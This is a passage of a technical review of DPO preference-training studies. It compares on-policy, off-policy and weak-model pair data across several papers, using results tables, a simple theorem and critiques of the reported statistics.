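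They first tested this with bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 per response. Fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with almost every word a heading. DPO on the reversed pairs lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on each side gave 6.1. The model had learned to write more headings rather than to aim for a particular number. The formula for DPO's optimum predicts this kind of overshoot when $\beta$ is small.

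For a realistic test, Geng and colleagues used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the same starting checkpoint as Pan and colleagues. For the standard preference data for this model, from the Tülu 3 project, GPT-4o scored the responses, which came from models with up to 72 billion parameters. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but had one small model write every chosen response and a smaller model from the same family write every rejected response, with no judge.

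| Preference data | Chosen author's own average | Trained model, average of 11 tests | Trained model, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 | 12.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 15.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 24.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 36.1% |
| Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 | 32.8% |

The best weak pairs did as well as the Tülu 3 data, although they were entirely off-policy and written by two small models. The Tülu 3 data included responses from much stronger models, and Pan and colleagues cite Tülu 3 as a recipe that also mixes in on-policy responses generated beforehand.

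A model that is weak on average can still be better than the starting model at some tasks, though. Qwen 2.5 3B has about the same average as the starting model, but it scores 63.1% on competition mathematics against the starting model's 31.2%. Its average is low partly because it does badly on a reading test (31.5% against 61.2%). Some of the improvement could therefore come from training on the answers of a model that is better at mathematics. The arithmetic results for the smallest pair are harder to explain this way. Qwen 2.5 1.5B solves 66.2% of grade-school problems and the starting model solves 76.0%, yet training on the weaker model's answers raised the starting model's score to 79.8%.

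Geng and colleagues then built 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and always used the larger model's response as the chosen one. Results improved with the preference gap until it reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Raising the quality of the chosen responses helped until the model that wrote them was about as good as the model being trained, and made little difference after that. This may partly explain why the quality of chosen responses had such a large effect in Pan and colleagues' study, if many of their poorer chosen responses were worse than what the model already wrote.

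Only two of the 21 datasets made the model worse. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses, and a model with 32 or 14 billion parameters wrote the rejected ones. The chosen and rejected responses both became less likely during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the model learned to avoid good answers. The 72-billion-parameter model's responses were just as off-policy when the rejected responses came from a much smaller model, but they worked well. In Tang and colleagues' data from a strong policy, which hardly helped, a strong model also wrote both the chosen and rejected responses, and the gap in quality between them was probably small.

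One of their experiments used on-policy chosen responses, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. Its average over eight tests rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training the same model on UltraFeedback pairs, whose responses came from weaker models, raised the average to 64.5. The two runs used different prompts and the gains are small, but the results show no sign that the model benefited from having written the chosen responses itself.

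They also explain the effect with a theorem about a much simpler learner, one that gives yes-or-no answers by checking which side of a plane an input falls on. A vector $\theta$ describes the learner, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between $\theta$ and the true vector $\theta^*$. A stronger teacher $\theta_c$ supplies the chosen answers and a weaker teacher $\theta_r$ the rejected ones. On average, training moves the student in the direction

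$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

The component of this difference along $\theta^*$ is positive whenever the first teacher is more accurate, even if the student is better than both. For teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy, the cosines of their angles to $\theta^*$ are 0.59 and 0.31, so this component is 0.28. The rest of the difference is error. With many dimensions, random errors are nearly perpendicular to the student's own error, so a moderate amount of training does little harm. Above 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers improve a student with 80% accuracy.

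The theorem explains how weak pairs can help but has little to do with the on-policy question. The student has only two possible answers, so it never has to learn a response that it would almost never write. The theorem also assumes that the teachers' errors are random, which is doubtful for language models.

### Habits that give away the label

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that a fixed pair of generators makes systematic errors. If one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, any difference in their habits predicts the label. Suppose the larger model uses bold type in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%. Someone who always picks the response with bold type, and tosses a coin when both or neither have it, will find the chosen response 75% of the time. For any feature that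 the two models use at rates $p_c$ and $p_r$, this accuracy is

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|$$

Adding more pairs from the same two models doesn't help, because each model's writing patterns stay the same. If many models each write some of the chosen and some of the rejected responses, these patterns partly cancel out.

To test this, Curci and colleagues started with the preference dataset for OLMo2-1B-SFT, a small open model. Many models had written the responses in this dataset, and a language model had judged them. The researchers kept the prompts but replaced the responses with new ones from a fixed pair of models, such as Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, and tried five such pairs. OLMo2-1B-SFT gained 4.8 points on average from the original data and lost 0.1 from the fixed pairs' responses. For four other models, they also tried responses from nine sources, using a rough ranking of the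 sources instead of a judge.

| Model in training | Many authors, judged | Fixed pair, average of five | Nine authors, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

Policies trained on fixed pairs ranked the training pairs correctly about 27 percentage points more often than those trained on the original data, yet did worse on the tests. We would expect this if they had learned to recognise which model wrote each response. Length was one clue, since Qwen3-4B wrote a longer response than Qwen3-0.6B in 82% of pairs, while the chosen response was longer in only 55% of the original pairs. For one pair of generators, a simple classifier could separate their arithmetic answers perfectly by formatting alone.

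But Curci and colleagues have only indirect evidence that these clues caused the poor results, because using nine authors also changed the quality of the responses and the size of the gaps. For the three models that benefited, the change closed only a sixth to two-fifths of the difference from the judged data, so the judge's labels probably matter as well.

It is also unclear why Curci and colleagues' results are so much worse than those of Geng and colleagues, who raised OLMo-2-7B-SFT's average score from 50.0 to 55.0 by training it to prefer Qwen 2.5 3B's responses over those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The two papers share no combination of trained model and generators. Many of Curci and colleagues' generators were much stronger than the models they trained, and their fixed-pair data damaged those models unless the learning rate was unusually low.

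They mainly compare different kinds of off-policy data, but Mistral-7B was one of the nine models that wrote the responses. Under their sampling scheme, it wrote one of the two responses in about 22% of the pairs. It was also the only model that did no better when trained on responses from all nine models than on responses from a fixed pair. Mistral-7B gained little from any dataset, so this is weak evidence, but including a modest share of on-policy responses clearly did not fix this.

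This suggests another possible advantage of on-policy pairs. When the policy writes both responses, the label can't indicate which model wrote a response. The same is true of two samples from any other single model, so this advantage comes from having one author and is unrelated to exposure bias. It isn't enough by itself, since Tang and colleagues' strong policy also wrote both responses in each pair.

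### What the developers of Olmo 3 did

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, applies these ideas at a larger scale. For the version that reasons step by step, Qwen3-32B generated every chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one. The developers chose this pairing partly because few open models produced visible reasoning, so they had no varied pool of models to draw on.

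DPO on these pairs raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 70.3 to 72.9. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone lowered it to 64.5, even though the model that wrote them averages 83.2 on the same tests. The developers think the chosen responses were weaker than the data the 7-billion-parameter model had already learned from. Quality alone doesn't easily explain why the same responses helped in DPO but hurt in fine-tuning.

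For the version without visible reasoning, the *Olmo 3* developers compared several ways of building the pairs.

| Preference data | Average score | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 23.8% |
| Data from the previous model, OLMo 2 | 55.5 | 35.2% |
| Newer authors and a better judge | 55.4 | 47.5% |
| The same, with weak models always among the authors | 56.3 | 44.4% |
| The same, with the worst response always rejected | 57.4 | 47.0% |
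| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 57.6 | 46.1% |
| Judged pairs and Qwen3 pairs combined | 60.4 | 49.8% |

Better authors and a better judge raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 12 points but left the average unchanged. Making the rejected responses worse then raised the average by two points but did not raise the AlpacaEval 2 win rate. Which change matters more therefore seems to depend on the test, and Pan and colleagues' clearest evidence that the quality of the chosen responses matters came from AlpacaEval 2.

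Combining the two kinds of pairs worked better than using either alone, which fits Curci and colleagues' case for varied authors. The developers also limited one of the clues, length, by keeping only those conversational pairs whose responses differed by at most 100 tokens.

These experiments show that DPO can produce large gains from responses that the policy did not write. They don't show whether on-policy pairs would have done better, because none of the runs used DPO on the model's own responses. Some of the responses may also have resembled the policy's own. The reasoning model's fine-tuning data included many responses by QwQ-32B, an earlier model from the makers of Qwen3, so the model may already have reasoned somewhat like Qwen3.

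After DPO on off-policy pairs, the developers also trained the model on its own responses with reinforcement learning. In a single run of each variant, the average score was 70.1 after fine-tuning alone, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with reinforcement learning added instead, and 74.1 with both. Off-policy pairs were useful here as preparation for on-policy training.

Saving computing power is another reason to start with off-policy pairs. During reinforcement learning of the 32-billion-parameter model, the developers used about five times as much computing power to generate responses as to train on them. A developer can generate an off-policy dataset once and reuse it for many training runs, which may be worth doing even if on-policy pairs would teach the model somewhat more.

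## For which models, tasks and mixtures does on-policy data help?

The *Olmo 3* developers trained first on off-policy pairs and then on the model's own responses. Sun and colleagues (ICLR 2026) tested how much the order matters by running two rounds of DPO with every possible sequence of on-policy and off-policy data. The better type of data depended on the model, and for one model it changed between rounds.

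### Two rounds in every order

The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback. For the on-policy pairs, the checkpoint at the start of each round generated two responses to every UltraFeedback prompt. PairRM labelled both kinds of pair, so neither had a better judge. The three main models differed in how much training they already had. Meta had trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on human preferences before releasing it. Zephyr, here a fine-tuned Mistral 7B, had only been trained to imitate chat responses. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, had no chat training until Sun and colleagues fine-tuned it on the same chat data. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

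| Training | Llama-3 | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Off-policy | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| On-policy | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

In the first round, Llama-3 gained more from its own responses (9.5 points) than from the static UltraFeedback data (3.1 points), while Zephyr gained less (5.6 points against 12.7). In their abstract, Sun and colleagues therefore describe on-policy data as three times as effective as static data for Llama-3 and 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. But after an off-policy round, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own new responses and 3.0 from more off-policy training.

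Phi-2 lost 1.6 points with its own responses and gained 0.2 with UltraFeedback. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a win rate of 5% has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and many of the differences for Phi-2 could be chance. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B both did better with off-policy data in all three comparisons, but many of these differences could also be chance, and Pythia never won more than 2.8% of the time.

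### Variety first, quality later

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern with two stages. In the early stage, preference injection, the model rarely writes the kind of response the labeller likes, so it learns little from comparing its own samples and needs diverse examples from other sources. In the later stage, preference fine-tuning, it already writes such responses fairly often, and the quality of the data matters more. This explanation resembles the coverage argument about starting models that rarely succeed.

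Zephyr's answer lengths fit this account. They averaged 824 characters before DPO, 1,278 after an on-policy round and 1,903 after an off-policy round. PairRM may favour fuller answers, which are common in UltraFeedback but rare among Zephyr's own samples. In one published example, the original Zephyr completes "She was wearing a ____ dress" with "Red". The version with the highest win rate, trained off-policy and then on-policy, gives a long numbered list of dresses with example sentences, so part of what the model learned was to elaborate.

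Sun and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each prompt and trained Zephyr on these pairs, to separate the effects of variety and quality from the effect of authorship. The responses are off-policy for Zephyr, but both responses in a pair come from one model, as in on-policy data. They are also good, with a randomly selected Llama response beating UltraFeedback's chosen response 59% of the time in a length-controlled comparison by GPT-4 Turbo.

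| Zephyr's training data | Gain in the first round | Gain after an off-policy round |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, many authors | 12.7 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3's responses | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Zephyr's own responses | 5.6 | 12.5 |

In the first round, the better responses helped less than half as much as UltraFeedback's, which fits poorly with the view that the quality of the chosen response matters most. It also made no difference whether Llama-3 or Zephyr had written the pairs. In the second round, training Zephyr on its own responses worked four points better than training it on Llama-3's, although Llama-3 was still the stronger model on AlpacaEval 2. This is some evidence that models learn better from their own responses, but it depends on the correction for length, since the uncorrected win rates were almost the same (36.9% and 37.0%).

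The second off-policy round apparently reused the same UltraFeedback pairs, which may be why it added so little. Repetition can't explain why Llama-3's responses became more useful, because those responses were new to Zephyr in both rounds. So the finding that a model benefits from different data at different stages of training seems sound.

The evidence that the early stage needs diversity is weaker. Sun and colleagues measure diversity during training by the difference in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses. But two very different responses can have the same probability, and two similar ones can have very different probabilities if one is longer. DPO training also changes this difference. The UltraFeedback pairs may simply have had a wider preference gap, since two samples from one model are often about equally good.

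Two other studies suggest that the gap, or quality, is the explanation. *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained another fine-tuned Mistral 7B from the Zephyr project, either on its own responses or on those of the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with the best of five samples paired with the worst in both cases. The off-policy pairs gave a significantly higher win rate. An early-stage model can therefore learn more from off-policy data than from its own responses even when the data comes from a single model, at least if that model is strong enough.

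In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) used a dataset in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and PairRM had picked the best and the worst. They used it to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself and a Llama-3-8B base model that they had only fine-tuned on instructions.

| Model in training | Before DPO | UltraFeedback | Llama-3-Instruct's responses |
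|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned only | 9.6% | 17.3% | 19.9% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | 28.6% | 32.3% |

The fine-tuned model started about as low as Zephyr, yet it learned more from Llama-3-Instruct's responses than from UltraFeedback's, which came from many models. Sun and colleagues found the reverse for Zephyr, also using Llama-3-Instruct's responses but with only two samples per prompt. A wider gap between the best and worst responses in the first experiment could explain the difference, though the models and training settings also differed.

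The comparison also roughly tests whether it matters that a model wrote the responses it trains on. Llama-3-Instruct's responses beat UltraFeedback by 3.7 points when used to train Llama-3-Instruct itself, and by 2.6 points when used to train the fine-tuned model, which didn't write them. Most of their advantage therefore came from something other than being on-policy. The two models are closely related, though, so the responses may have been fairly similar to what the fine-tuned model would write.

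### Choosing the source by a vote

Sun and colleagues propose a test to determine which stage a model is in before training. It takes about 3% as much compute as one pass of DPO training. The model writes two responses to each of 2,000 prompts, and PairRM compares each response with both UltraFeedback responses to the same prompt. $V_{\text{on}}$ is the number of comparisons the model's responses win, and $V_{\text{off}}$ is the number the UltraFeedback responses win. If $V_{\text{off}}$ is larger, the model is in the early stage and should train on off-policy data. Otherwise, it should train on its own responses.

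The caption of their results table defines the score as $V_{\text{off}}/(V_{\text{off}}+V_{\text{on}})$ and puts a model in the early stage when the score is below 0.5. That contradicts the algorithm, under which the early stage is the case where this fraction is above 0.5. The caption has the counts the wrong way round, and the score has to be

$$\frac{V_{\text{on}}}{V_{\text{on}}+V_{\text{off}}}$$

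On that reading the scores make sense, as the share of comparisons that the model's own responses win.

| Model | Before DPO | After an off-policy round | After an on-policy round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 62% | 66% | 69% |
| Zephyr | 40% | 66% | 58% |
| Phi-2 | 23% | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 47% | 38% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 22% | 26% | 24% |

The rule picked the better data in 14 of these 15 cases, if we count the small differences for the weakest models. Sun and colleagues justify it with an imagined distribution $\pi_G$ that reproduces the labeller's preferences:

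$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\log \pi_G(y_1 \mid x) - \log \pi_G(y_2 \mid x)\big)$$

Under Bradley-Terry, $\pi_G$ is proportional to $e^{r^*}$, so it favours responses with high rewards. The test is meant to show whether the policy or the off-policy source is closer to $\pi_G$. Since $\pi_G$ can't be computed, the test measures how often each source would rank two responses as the labeller does. It assumes that the policy always gives its own response a higher probability than an off-policy one, which held in 84% to 97% of the comparisons checked. Under that assumption, the policy agrees with the labeller exactly when the labeller prefers the policy's response, so the test reduces to counting how often that happens.

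The derivation has a gap, because two distributions can rank all responses identically and still differ greatly. One might give three responses probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and another 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005. The simplified measure mostly captures relative quality as the labeller sees it. It doesn't capture diversity, which is supposed to matter in the early stage. A model that gave the same excellent answer every time would win nearly every comparison, but each of its pairs would contain two identical responses, so it would learn nothing from them.

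In the experiment with Llama-3, its responses were better than UltraFeedback's, so a vote between the two sources would probably have favoured them in both rounds. In the first round, Zephyr would have scored seven points lower with Llama-3's responses than with UltraFeedback's.

The rule's one failure with DPO was Zephyr after an on-policy round. Its own responses won 58% of the votes, but training on them then added 5.5 points, compared with 8.5 from training on UltraFeedback. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the lower quality of Zephyr's responses, which won 46% of length-controlled comparisons against UltraFeedback's. GPT-4 judged those comparisons, whereas PairRM cast the votes. The two judges therefore disagreed about which responses were better, and the one that resembled the benchmark's judge was right. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the labeller and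 the off-policy dataset, and that changing either can put the same model in a different stage.

Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with SLiC in place of DPO, and the rule again mostly worked, with one severe exception. After an off-policy round, Llama-3's own responses won 66% of the votes, so by the rule, on-policy data should have helped. Instead, training on it cut the win rate by 16.2 points, from 28.9% to 12.7%. The paper reports the drop as 11.9 points, measured from the untrained model. The same sequence with DPO raised Llama-3's win rate to 40.6%, so they suspect the loss function, but they don't identify the cause.

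### Mathematics, code and open-ended writing

The best data may also depend on the task. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) used DPO to train one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback's responses and another on the model's own responses. The same 27-billion-parameter reward model labelled both sets. They sorted the AlpacaEval 2 prompts by topic and compared the two models on four kinds of task.

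| Task | Advantage of on-policy data, in points |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | +5.7 |
| Code | +7.0 |
| Creative writing | −2.9 |
| Personal recommendations | −3.3 |

They conclude that on-policy data helps with tasks that have a right answer, and off-policy data helps with tasks where people's tastes differ. This is plausible because a model's own failed solutions contain the mistakes it makes, while a poem can be good in many ways that would rarely appear in one model's responses.

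But the figures are too uncertain to establish this. The 805 prompts fall into 16 categories, averaging about 50 each, and a win rate of around 30% on 50 prompts has a standard error of more than six percentage points. The judge also scored the mathematics and code answers by preference, without checking whether they were correct. For mathematics, the experiment by Yan and colleagues is better evidence for on-policy pairs, because they checked final results.

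Li and Khashabi also checked whether the advantage of on-policy data depends on answer length, to rule out length as an explanation for the results on mathematics and code. The check is also relevant to exposure bias. If on-policy data helped mainly by preventing errors from accumulating, its advantage should grow as answers get longer. It did not grow for either group of tasks. However, splitting a few dozen prompts further by length leaves wide margins of error, so they could have missed a modest effect.

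Over all prompts, off-policy and on-policy training had almost equal win rates, at 27.9% and 27.3%. Sun and colleagues found a large on-policy advantage for the earlier Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had nearly the same score before training. They set $\beta$ to 0.01, while Li and Khashabi used 0.1. A lower $\beta$ may let the choice of dataset affect the results more. The two studies also used different reward models.

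A low starting score doesn't determine which kind of data works better either. Li and Khashabi's other model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, began at 8.5%, about where Zephyr began. It gained 6.7 points from its own responses and 5.7 from UltraFeedback, whereas Zephyr did much better with off-policy data.

### Half of each

In SIMPLEMIX, half of the training data is on-policy and half is off-policy. The starting checkpoint writes the on-policy responses, which stay fixed during training. Li and Khashabi compared the mixture with each source alone and with two more elaborate methods, Song and colleagues' HyPO and Shi and colleagues' mixed sampler, using the same number of training pairs for each. Their prompts came from UltraFeedback (UF) and HelpSteer2 (HS2), a smaller dataset with responses from Nvidia's models, Mixtral and people.

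| Length-controlled win rate | Tülu-3, UF | Tülu-3, HS2 | Llama-3.1, UF | Llama-3.1, HS2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 8.5% | 8.5% | 24.4% | 24.4% |
| Off-policy | 14.2% | 14.7% | 27.9% | 24.8% |
| On-policy | 15.2% | 15.3% | 27.3% | 25.1% |
| HyPO | 18.1% | 18.2% | 27.9% | 27.2% |
| Mixed sampler | 17.3% | 17.8% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| Half and half | 20.6% | 21.1% | 29.4% | 29.1% |

The mixture scored highest in every column. Li and Khashabi's abstract reports an average gain of 6.03 points over on-policy and off-policy DPO, but this figure is for Tülu-3 alone, averaged over both datasets and both baselines. The same average is 3.0 points for Llama-3.1 and 4.5 for the two models together. The reported advantage of 3.05 points over the more complex methods is also for Tülu-3 alone, and the advantage for Llama-3.1 is 1.8 points.

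Mixing may help because the off-policy half adds variety. Li and Khashabi tested this by making Llama-3.1's own responses more varied. Sampling at higher temperatures lowered the win rate slightly, from 26.9% at a temperature of 1 to 26.2% at 3. Asking the model for responses unlike its previous ones lowered it to 21.4%. Both methods also lowered the reward model's scores, so the added variety came with lower quality. The mixed data had a much higher average reward (−3.4, against −9.4 for the model's own responses at a temperature of 1), which may explain some of the benefit of mixing.

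They then tested which off-policy pairs are worth keeping by selecting between 10% and 50% of UltraFeedback on one of four criteria: high total reward, high probability under the model, a wide preference gap, or low similarity between the two responses. Selecting by reward gave the best results at every share except 50%, so the quality of the responses seems to matter more than their probability under the model.

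But the measure of familiarity was poor because it summed the log-probabilities of all tokens, which favours short responses. A 200-token response with a typical token probability of 24% totals about −285. A 50-token response with a typical token probability of only 10% totals about −115, so it counts as more familiar even though its tokens are less probable. An average per token, like the one in WPO, would have been a fairer test. In a final experiment, combining the highest-reward 40% of UltraFeedback with an equal amount of on-policy data did better than the ordinary mixture.

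### Starting with another model's words

Wang and colleagues combine the two sources within a single response. A stronger model writes the first few tokens, and the model being trained continues from there. They reason that the opening largely determines how good a response will be. When they scored the first 100 tokens of Llama-3's responses, the scores had a correlation of 0.81 with those of the full responses. Some responses were shorter than 100 tokens, so their two scores were identical, which inflates the correlation.

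In one of their examples, the prompt asks for a particular event, and the model in training declines to give one. Requiring its response to begin with "A few years ago" is enough to get it to describe an event in detail.

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct supplied the off-policy text for the main comparison, and Gemma-2-9B-it was one of the models trained. The table includes a fourth kind of data, for which Gemma rewrote Qwen's complete responses in its own words. The WPO weight measures familiarity and is close to 1 for a model's own samples.

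| Source of the responses | Average reward | Familiarity | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8% | 54.6% |
| Gemma | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen's opening, Gemma's continuation | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9% | 60.8% |
| Qwen's response, rewritten by Gemma | 0.151 | 0.68 | 68.4% | 56.9% |

These rows come closer than most experiments to separating familiarity from quality. Qwen's responses and Gemma's rewritten versions had the same average reward, but the rewritten versions were more familiar and led to a win rate 2.6 points higher. The continued responses had nearly the same reward, were more familiar still, and raised the win rate by another 3.5 points. Comparing Gemma's ordinary responses with the continued ones shows the effect of quality, since familiarity was almost equal and the higher reward came with a win rate 3.5 points higher. Both familiarity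 and quality seem to matter for this model.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, however, because Wang and colleagues tuned the learning rate and opening length for their own method but ran on-policy DPO with settings recommended in earlier work. Average reward also doesn't show whether the preference gaps were equal. With WPO in place of DPO, the rewritten responses reached 75.7% on AlpacaEval 2, the highest score in the paper. A loss that gives more weight to pairs the model is likely to produce may therefore recover part of the performance lost by training on text it is unlikely to produce.

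The order was the same for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 46.9% for Qwen's responses, 48.1% for its own and 50.6% for the continued ones. The on-policy advantage of 1.2 points is much smaller than the 6.3 points in the first round of Sun and colleagues' experiment, where the off-policy responses came from older and often weaker models. Much of the apparent disadvantage of off-policy data may therefore come from poor responses. But responses from a strong model don't guarantee a good result. With off-policy responses from Athene-70B, Gemma reached only 57.2%, eleven points below its result with its own responses.

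A borrowed opening of two to ten tokens worked best. The average reward rose quickly over that range and more slowly up to about 50 tokens, while the response became steadily less familiar to the model. With such a short opening, almost all prefixes in the response are still on-policy or nearly so. When both responses in a pair begin with the same borrowed words, DPO's effort to make those words more likely in the preferred response exactly cancels its effort to make them less likely in the rejected one, so the model learns only how to continue them.

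### How much is enough, and can there be too much?

The best share of on-policy data varied widely between studies. Pan and colleagues got nearly all of their gain from a 10% on-policy share and no more from 20%. Li and Khashabi found that an even split between on-policy and off-policy data worked best for both of their models. They kept the total number of pairs constant, so each added on-policy pair replaced an off-policy one, and the best share must depend on how good the replaced pairs were.

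*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on the open models that several of these studies start from, compares three kinds of preference data built from the same prompts: pairs written entirely by other models, pairs in which the developers' own fine-tuned model wrote one of the two responses, and a combination of both. Including the model's own responses improved the average score. The report calls the second kind "strictly on-policy", although other models wrote half of the responses.

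In the final data for the 8-billion-parameter model, 19,444 of 271,409 pairs (7%) were on-policy in this sense, so the model had written less than 4% of the responses. The developers kept the on-policy pairs from their first set of prompts and then added further prompt sources, most of them with responses from other models, so the small share doesn't show that a larger one would have been worse.

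Deng and colleagues found that most of the pairs in purely on-policy training were unnecessary. In each of three rounds, the policy wrote responses to 20,000 prompts and a reward model picked the best and worst for each prompt. They compared training on all the pairs with training on only 5,000 per round. For these 5,000, several signals, including the implicit reward of a small model trained with DPO, all indicated that the chosen response was clearly better. After three rounds, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 48.5% with the selected pairs and 44.5% with all of them. The fine-tuned base model reached 32.3% and 29.0% respectively, although selection had slightly lowered its score in the first round.

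The likely reason is that the best and worst of a model's samples are often close in quality, so comparing them may not be meaningful, although the text is familiar to the model. Deng and colleagues found that pairs that one reward model scored far apart could be ambiguous under another, even though the two reward models did about equally well on a standard test.

Pan and colleagues are concerned that larger on-policy shares make training unstable, but the on-policy experiments in the two works they cite don't support this. *Tulu 3* reports an improvement in its ablation. Deng and colleagues do mention instability, but they mean that competing methods for selecting data give uneven results. Yan and colleagues found that fully on-policy pairs were the most stable of their four combinations, and Wang and colleagues attribute instability to off-policy data. Li and Khashabi saw no clear relation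 between the on-policy share and the variation in their results.

Some training runs have nevertheless failed badly, most clearly when Llama-3 collapsed under SLiC. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, policies trained on their own labels also got worse in the third round. These cases involved an unusual loss function and an unreliable labeller, respectively, so they don't show that a large on-policy share is dangerous in ordinary DPO.

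A loss of variety is a more plausible danger. Li and Khashabi note that a model's own responses to a prompt often begin alike, and Sun and colleagues warn that on-policy reinforcement learning can make a policy settle on mediocre responses and stop exploring. The same could happen in repeated rounds of DPO. Suppose a reward model scores rhyming poems slightly above free verse. The rhyming poem then wins every otherwise equal pair, and each round makes free verse rarer, until hardly any pairs include it. Off-policy data would keep supplying free verse for comparison.

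A loss of variety might explain why on-policy training did worse on creative writing, but none of these experiments tested this. AlpacaEval 2 scores one answer to each prompt, so a model that had lost all its variety could still do well. Detecting the loss would require comparing several sampled answers to the same prompt before and after training.
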